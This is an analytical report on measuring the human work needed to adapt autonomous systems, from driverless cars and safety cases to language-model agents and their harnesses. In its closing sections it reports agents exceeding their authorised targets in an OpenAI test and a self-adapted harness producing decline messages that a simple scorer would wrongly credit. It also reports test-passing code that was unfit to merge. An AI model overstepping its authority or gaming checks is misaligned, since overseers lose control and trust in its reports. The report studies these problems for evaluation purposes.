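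She had two reasons. First, the cars were not in their final form. Manufacturers were still changing the laser sensors, and each new sensor meant recalibrating and retraining the software that combined the sensors' data. Second, the environment was not realistic for a product meant to sell widely, because the cars could not work reliably in rain, snow or low sun, or where lane markings had faded.

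Mistaking level 6 for level 7 can be expensive. Cummings cites a GAO review of military programmes that had rated their technologies at level 7 when they were really at level 6. The review found that 60% of the growth in the programmes' costs came after production had started. This is one of the few figures on the cost of getting from a demonstration to real use, but it covers weapons programmes and does not separate adaptation from other causes of overspending.

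A machine can also be rated mature when one of its parts is not. Versions of the Boeing 737 had flown for over fifty years, which put the aircraft at level 9. Cummings thinks the new control software on the 737 MAX was probably at level 5 or 6, and argues that the whole aircraft was only as mature as its least mature component. She points out that the word "software" appears nowhere in NASA's levels, which engineers wrote mainly for hardware.

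In a more general claim about machine learning, Cummings distinguishes bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture from sensor data, from top-down reasoning, which fills in the picture from experience and expectation. A person who sees half a stop sign behind a branch uses top-down reasoning to infer the rest. In 2017 a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas collided with a lorry that was slowly backing up. The lorry's driver expected the shuttle to make room, as a human driver would have done, but the shuttle had no rule for this and could not reverse.

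Engineers usually respond to such failures by collecting more examples and retraining. Cummings compares this to plugging holes in a dyke, and says the workload is "extremely high" each time a sensor operates in new conditions. This is close to Woods's question, because she treats the work of adapting the system as a sign that it has not learned anything general.

Her verdict on driverless cars is out of date. Waymo's cars would now fit the description of level 9 on the surface streets of Phoenix. Her claim that machine learning could not cope with such ambiguity "for the foreseeable future" also looks too strong after a 68% reduction in crashes, unless ambiguous situations cause few of the crashes human drivers have. But the distinction between relevant and realistic environments has held up well. Cars that drove competently on ordinary streets still went into floodwater and closed freeway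 lanes. A readiness level makes more sense for a system in particular conditions than for the system alone, so the same car might be at level 9 on dry city streets and level 6 in snow.

A clear advantage of a readiness level over a turnaround figure is that people can assign it before there is anything to adapt. Woods's test needs a working demonstration, so it can't help a funding agency choose between two ideas at level 3. Readiness levels also expose gaps in integration, as when every component works but nobody has run them together.

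However, the levels give only an order and don't measure how much work separates one from the next. The step from 6 to 7 may take far longer than the five steps before it. Suppose two laundry robots both reach level 9 in a hotel, and both drop to level 6 when their owners move them to a hospital. Their ratings are identical even if one robot needs far more turnaround work than the other to return to level 9.

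### Operational design domains and safety cases

Engineers call the conditions attached to a rating or an approval the operational design domain. The system is meant to run only under those conditions. For a driverless car, they might include certain streets, speeds, hours and kinds of weather. A sensible operator keeps the domain inside the car's competence envelope, with some margin, but has to estimate where the envelope ends.

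A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated domain. Its writers break a main claim into smaller claims and support each one with tests, analysis or records. They should also state their assumptions so that a reviewer can challenge them.

A safety case might include the claim that a driverless car won't endanger anyone by entering floodwater in a certain city. The supporting argument might be that the car detects standing water, that it stops or turns round when the water could be deep, and that the operator keeps cars off low-lying roads during heavy rain. Each part needs its own evidence. The Waymo car that a flood swept away in San Antonio had detected the water and slowed down before driving in. A test of detection would have supported the first part of the argument but not the second. Writing out the argument makes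 such a gap easier to find.

A good safety case can therefore explain why a failure should not lead to harm, which neither a crash rate nor a turnaround figure does. It can also cover events too rare to have happened yet. But the people who write it usually want approval, and they can produce a tidy argument that leaves out the hazard that matters. Boeing's narrow view of what belonged to MCAS would have produced that kind of argument. Turnaround work is harder to explain away, because whether the engineers had to spend three months on the new case is a question of fact.

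### What the Pentagon asks of testers

In its September 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases, among other practices. The guidebook is mainly for independent government teams that test military systems able to act physically on their own. It is guidance, not a directive, and it doesn't cover commercial systems with no military purpose.

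The department starts from the premise that no human operator is in continuous control. The machine has to observe, orient, decide and act by itself, repeatedly, in widely varying conditions. This moves much of the responsibility for safety from the user to the designers, developers and testers. Testers also face requirements that are too broad, too narrow or impossible to test, and learned components whose performance in untested situations is unknown. The department says that measures of how well people and autonomous machines work together are not yet mature.

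The department asks testers to break both the mission and the system into parts, then combine evidence from successive rounds of testing instead of relying on one large trial at the end. They should use simulation heavily, and mix live trials with ones in which some of the people or equipment are simulated. The guidebook also covers adversarial testing, in which testers actively try to make the system fail, and has a chapter on searching for the boundaries of performance, as Mullins and colleagues did with underwater vehicles.

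The department also recommends cognitive instrumentation and runtime assurance. In the first, testers record the system's internal workings to see why it acted as it did. In the second, a simpler and better-understood safeguard monitors the system during use and intervenes when it approaches a limit. Other recommendations are to certify systems task by task and to test them after acceptance.

The guidebook's programme covers much more than the turnaround test, including hazards, internal decisions and safeguards, none of which appear in a count of hours. The guidebook also lists "mission evolution", or changing missions, among its challenges, which is the situation Woods had in mind. Yet no heading in its long list of methods is about measuring the labour of adapting a system to a changed mission. A test team could add that measurement with little extra work, since iterative testing already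 produces a series of versions, dates and results.

### Turnaround records as evidence for a wider domain

Turnaround records would seem most useful when an operator wants to widen its domain, for example from city streets to freeways. The operator already has a safety case for the streets and has to extend it. If its cars drive 200,000 freeway miles a week, they would take about 26 years to cover 275 million miles, so the operator can't wait for evidence about deaths. The case has to rest on other evidence, and a log of the work done to prepare for freeways is an obvious candidate.

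The hours of work don't support the central claim, that the cars are safe enough on freeways, because they show what people did, not how well it turned out. The test results at the end of the log are relevant, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. If the cars handle 300 staged lane closures without a mistake, the formula above gives 95% confidence only that they fail at fewer than 1 in 100. A fleet that met 1,000 closures a week could pass this test and still drive into nearly ten of them every week.

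The log is much better evidence that widening the domain has not damaged performance in the old one, because it includes the results of rerunning the earlier cases. A regulator could ask for these results with every extension, and they would be directly relevant to faults such as the one with school buses.

A turnaround record can also help a regulator judge whether the developers have understood the new conditions. The most informative entries are the problems that appeared after the team thought it had finished. If an operator has extended its domain five times and had to reopen the work four times, a claim that the sixth extension is complete deserves little trust. Waymo's freeway repair took 79 days from the first listed event to the last updated car. A safety case that cited this figure in July 2026 would have presented the repair as a quick success, but by November cars were entering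 closed lanes again. Turnaround records in a safety case should therefore stay open, with later failures added to the original entry.

An operator protects people from a fault it has missed by quickly noticing the fault and restricting the cars. Operators may also want to cite short repair times as evidence that they can deal with such faults, so the log should record the time needed to notice and restrict separately from the time needed to repair. Suppose a hidden fault causes one dangerous event in every 2 million freeway miles, and the cars drive 200,000 of those miles a week. The first event comes after ten weeks on average. If the cars keep driving during an eight-week repair, the expected number of further events is 0.8. If the operator takes them off freeways the same day, that number is close to zero, however long the repair takes.

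A buyer prefers a system that needs few hours of work, but a regulator should welcome many hours spent looking for hazards. If approval depended on a low total, teams would have a reason to stop looking early. A regulator should therefore ask for the itemised log without setting a target for the number of hours.

The most ambitious version of the proposal would use turnaround work to decide how far an old record applies to a new place. The less adaptation a new city needed, the more the miles driven in earlier cities would count. Little adaptation may mean that the cities are similar, but it may also mean that the team failed to notice the differences. The unchanged system's score on cases chosen by outsiders is better evidence of similarity, because it doesn't depend on how hard the developers looked.

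An operator in a dozen or more cities could test the idea by comparing the hours of work each city needed before opening with its crash rate in the first year, adjusted for differences in traffic. If the cities that needed more work also had more crashes, insurers could use the hours to set their weights. If there were no relation, the hours would be useful for planning budgets but not for predicting safety. No operator appears to have published these hours.

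## Software agents built on language models

A software agent built on a language model receives each new case as a few sentences of text and can start within seconds, whereas an operator may spend months preparing a self-driving car for a new city. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result and chooses another, until it finishes the task or stops without finishing it. Engineers use the term "harness" for the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

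If these agents could take on any new task without engineering, their turnaround figures would all be close to zero and the test would no longer help a buyer choose. Woods's own slides on AI agents recommend his coordination test, not the turnaround test. Other writers have used related ideas. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measures graceful extensibility as the highest level of stress at which a robot or other agent with a body still performs acceptably. Surfing Complexity's *Caveat promptor* (2025) applies a principle from Erik Hollnagel, another founder of resilience engineering, to people who use coding agents. This report interprets the studies below as evidence about turnaround work, which goes beyond what Woods or the researchers have claimed.

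### The case that little turnaround work remains

Ordinary software often breaks when a supplier renames a column in a data file, and a programmer has to rewrite the code that reads it. *DUCTILE* (2026), a study of agents in engineering analysis, argues that language models can handle many such changes because they can interpret context and reconcile data in different forms.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models after reordering data fields, changing date formats and renaming the inputs of the agents' tools. Most of the models did nearly as well as before, although no engineer had prepared them for the changes.

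Agents can also cope with much larger changes. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player must discover the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's newest flagship model needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels in one set-up. In another set-up, where it could write and run code, the model built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat, predict the patrols and check its predictions against what happened. Engineers used to write programs like these for each new case, and RoboAuto has taken over some of this work for robots.

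Preparing Astra for each new game therefore took close to zero person-hours. But ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. The games also contain all the information a player needs, whereas much of the information a worker needs is in other people's heads.

### The case that the work has moved

Suppose a shop has an agent that handles refunds and now wants it to handle warranty claims. Writing the request takes a minute, but somebody also has to connect the agent to the repair records, limit how much it may pay out, write down the rules that experienced staff know by heart, and collect old claims to test it on. All of this is turnaround work, even though none of it changes the model. *DUCTILE* defines an "agentic application" as a particular model, a set of standing instructions and a set of tool connections,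 configured for one engineering context.

Wording the instructions can take a lot of work. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls current methods "quite brittle" and reports that a comma can sometimes decide whether an approach works. Changing the memory system or the model can also have a large effect. A team that tries twenty wordings before it finds one that works is fitting the system by hand, even though it is writing English instead of code.

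Engineers also prepare the systems an agent uses. *Agency is the New Resilience*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, advises them to write error messages that explain why a request was invalid and to give resources clear identifiers, so that an agent can correct its own mistakes. Someone watching the agent recover might not realise how much the engineers had contributed. But good error messages help with every later task, so this work is closer to Woods's preparatory investment than to fitting one case.

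Some work is needed even when the task hasn't changed. *From Craft to Constitution* (2025) compares each new model release to a hardware replacement and calls for continuous re-verification. *Harness Resilience* argues that engineering teams must be able to keep working when their preferred harness changes its behaviour or becomes unavailable. If a company has 30 agents, spends four hours retesting each one after a model release, and adopts six releases a year, it will spend 720 hours a year retesting agents whose jobs haven't changed.

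Both arguments are persuasive because they concern different kinds of work. Agents have greatly reduced the programming a new task requires, but people still have to specify the task, connect the tools and check the result. A log that covered only programming would leave out most of the remaining work.

### One model in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. Its best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The scores compare the agent's use of actions with a human baseline, so they are not simply the share of games it completed.

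The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It carries forward the notes a model saves, but not the model's private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary.

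OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed in July that changing the harness can raise a model's score. After each move, the official harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped history with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own September results show a similar effect.

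The two headline scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The table compares the harnesses at the same setting and gives the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 points |
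| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 points |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 points |

Reasoning effort made a large difference with the Standard harness but hardly any with the other harness, where every run in the table was also cheaper. The choice of harness can therefore affect a score more than reasoning effort, which buyers might expect to be decisive.

The 37-point gap between the best scores doesn't measure the labour of adapting Astra. The dollar figures cover running the model, not building either harness, and the better result cost less. Both harnesses ran on the same benchmark, so the test didn't include a new case. OpenAI had built the two features for its own products long before this test, and they serve many other tasks.

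OpenAI's staff did the turnaround work when they studied Sol's attempts, noticed what information it was losing, identified the harness as the problem and wrote a new version of it. They haven't published how many hours this took. The figure would show how much work it took to raise the score on these games, but an assessor would still have to set a different kind of task to see whether the new harness needed more changes.

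Comparisons between models can also mislead when the harnesses differ. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness and Astra had not. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%. In a turnaround test, the frozen copy of an agent must therefore include the model, its harness, its settings and any notes the agent has saved.

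### Code that passes its tests and code fit to use

Coding agents provide some of the best evidence about the work people do after an agent has finished. In open-source projects, a maintainer reviews proposed changes, called pull requests, and either merges them into the project or sends them back. Most coding benchmarks replace the maintainer with automated tests.

*Research Update* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared two standards for an agent's code, passing tests and being fit to merge. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects and passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. The researchers reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and found none fit to merge as it stood, including four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of them also had documentation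 problems.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make one of the agent's 15 code changes fit to merge. The average was 26 minutes for changes that had passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for those that had failed. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks themselves, so repairing even code that had passed the tests would take about a third as long. These estimates are rough because METR's researchers made them by comparing the agent's code with the human version, without timing any actual repairs.

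They also leave out work that a turnaround log would include. The researchers built and tested a development environment for each task and spent a few hours refining the agent's instructions.

In a follow-up by METR (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by five models without being told who had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of those, which shows how much such judgements vary. After METR adjusted for this, about half of the agents' test-passing pull requests still weren't good enough to merge. The average acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the average automated test score.

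The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. The agents also had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the remaining faults. Those fixes would make the agents more useful, but writing and testing the instructions would be turnaround work.

FrontierCode, a newer benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, scores code by maintainers' criteria. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the benchmark's hardest subset, at 13.4%. This figure is second-hand and covers unusually hard tasks, so it can't be compared directly with METR's. Perhaps more relevantly, the maintainers spent over 40 hours per task turning their judgement into explicit criteria, so agreeing on a standard can itself take a lot of labour.

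### Repair and adaptation

METR's repair times measure work on the output of one task, so they are not turnaround figures. If the agent makes the same mistakes on the next task, someone has to repair those too. Adaptation changes the agent or its surroundings so that later tasks need less repair.

Suppose each change an agent makes to a company's main project normally needs 20 minutes of repair. The company then assigns the agent to an unfamiliar project, where each change needs 42 minutes. After ten changes, an engineer spends 11 hours writing a guide to the project's conventions and adding automatic checks, and repair time falls back to 20 minutes per change.

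The first 20 minutes on every change is a running cost, since the agent needed that much repair before. The turnaround work is the extra 22 minutes on each of the first ten changes, or 3.7 hours, plus the engineer's 11 hours, for a total of 14.7 hours. In general, if A is the time spent on adaptation, r the repair time per task in the old case, and r₁, r₂, …, rₙ the repair times for the n tasks before repair falls back to r, the total is

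A + (r₁ − r) + (r₂ − r) + … + (rₙ − r).

The guide saves 22 minutes per change, so it takes 30 more changes to recover the 11 hours the engineer spent on it. A company that expects only a dozen changes should skip the guide and accept 4.4 hours of extra repair. It should still log those hours, or the agent will seem to have needed no adaptation.

### Consistency apart from accuracy

Measuring any of this is harder if an agent succeeds on a task in one run and fails on it in another. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of agent reliability that are separate from average accuracy. They ran every task five times on two benchmarks, GAIA, which consists of general research tasks, and one that simulates customer service.

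For consistency of outcome, they calculate the share p of runs in which the agent succeeds on a task, then take

(2p − 1)²

and average it over all the tasks. Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the measure makes sense only alongside accuracy.

Consistency was low across all 15 models. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can solve a task in more ways. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster.

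Many models still had trouble when a request was reworded without changing its meaning, such as from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Oddly, they coped better with broken tools. In an older study, *Hell or High Water* (2025), agents could not reliably find a backup plan even when they were told in an error message that a function was unavailable and asked to try another. The later models may be better at this, but the tests also differed, since *Hell or High Water* required agents to work with functions that were new to them.

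Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness for each benchmark and acknowledge that other harnesses could give different results. Given the ARC-AGI-3 comparison, this is a serious limitation. The newest models they tested also predate Astra.

In a turnaround test, one successful run is weak evidence that the team has finished. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row. The number of successes the standard should require depends on whether a person will review the output. By Rabanser and colleagues' reasoning, an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten could be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. The same agent could therefore have a low turnaround figure as an assistant and a very high one when it works alone.

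### From trial to regular use

Researchers have studied agents in laboratories far more than in companies. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) surveyed 570 research contributions and found that only 39 (6.8%) drew on field evidence, even by its more generous count.

The largest field study appears to be *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents. It found that the teams achieved reliability through the design of the whole system rather than better algorithms. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) summarises the study as finding that about 70% of the agents relied on prompting an off-the-shelf model instead of training it further, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their work.

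These figures support both sides of the argument. Few teams retrained a model, a step that used to be among the most laborious parts of adaptation. But people stayed closely involved once the agents were in use. Under a ten-step limit, a 40-step job needs a person at least three times, and every new job takes up that person's time again. The survey is from 2025, and teams may well let newer agents run for longer.

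Checking also seems to require knowledge of the workplace. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), based on interviews with 19 practitioners, notes that people who build products on language models have to assess qualities that are specific to their setting and often hard to define. Benchmark scores help little with this.

Even the finishing point can be unclear. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners about moving machine-learning prototypes into production, and its pilot interviews had already shown that people understood "deployment" differently. One team might count the work as finished when the agent first goes live, and another when customers can rely on it. No published field study appears to record the hours that an agent already in use needed for its next job, which is the figure needed to answer Woods's question.

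### Counting the work when the agent adapts itself

Agents can also do some of the adaptation. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, kept a model fixed and had software rewrite the model's harness, including its instructions and stopping rules. They wanted the agent to recognise impossible tasks and decline them for the right reason. One such task was to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed.

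The software tried three new versions of the harness in each of eight rounds. Testing each version on 64 impossible tasks took 1,536 runs, which a person could hardly have supervised one by one. The share of command-line tasks that the agent handled correctly rose from 45.3% to 93.8%.

The software had used those same tasks to choose the harness. In separate experiments on shop customer service, the score rose from 42.2% to 60.9% on the tasks used for the search but stayed at 25% on 32 impossible tasks that the search had never used. The agent also became worse at ordinary work, completing 9 of 32 possible tasks instead of 19. Rewarding it for completing possible tasks as well as for declining impossible ones prevented this loss, but brought only two more successes on the unseen impossible tasks, which could easily be chance with one run per task.

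In effect, the software fitted the harness to particular cases, much as engineers do by hand. An assessor should therefore score a self-adapted agent only on cases it had no access to while adapting. The assessor should also rerun the agent's old cases.

An adapted system can also meet the standard in the wrong way. In one of Chen and colleagues' trials, a simple scoring rule would have credited the agent with 53 successes out of 64 for messages declining the task, all of which the harness had written. Agents may also exceed their authority. In a test OpenAI built to measure this, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra in none. Because OpenAI was testing its own models, a buyer should still check what an agent did as well as its final answer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise recommends measuring the whole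 course of a task.

All this checking is turnaround work, and it can easily take longer than the rest of that work combined. Suppose an agent adapts itself to warranty claims overnight, and the company wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1 decision in 100 is wrong. By the formula used for failure-free miles, somebody has to check about 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors. At five minutes each, that takes 25 hours. A limit of 1 error in 1,000 would require 3,000 checks and 250 hours. These hours depend on the standard and on how long each check takes, so a more capable agent doesn't reduce them unless its work is easier to check.

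A company can spend less time checking an agent's work if mistakes are easy to reverse or a program can reliably detect them. It can also spend less time by checking carelessly, and the log would record this as an improvement. Surfing Complexity applies to coding agents Hollnagel's principle that people trade thoroughness for speed. An agent that produces large amounts of code quickly makes that trade more tempting.

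One safeguard is to mix known errors into the work that people check. If a reviewer catches 30 of 40 planted errors, they are probably missing about a quarter of the real ones too, provided the planted errors are no easier to spot. The assessor can then require slower checking and add the extra hours to the total. Explanations from the agent may not solve the problem of missed errors. Woods cites a study in which AI explanations didn't improve the joint performance of people and machines. He also warns that people need new ways to see what is happening when they monitor automation that is itself monitoring automation.

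The log should therefore list the hours people spend writing the request, granting access, setting limits, checking and repairing. It should list the agent's computing separately, as with other units of turnaround work. Time the agent saved doesn't belong in the total. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has used AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI tools would have needed to reproduce each of 7,524 merged changes to OpenAI's Codex software. Such an estimate indicates the size of a job, but it doesn't show how long people worked on it.

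An agent that takes cases from written instructions often has no first build to use as a baseline, so an assessor could instead divide the hours people spent by the hours they would have needed without the agent. If the warranty case took 35 hours of human work and would have taken 140 hours to program by hand, the share is 25%. If later failures add 20 hours of repair, the share rises to about 39%.
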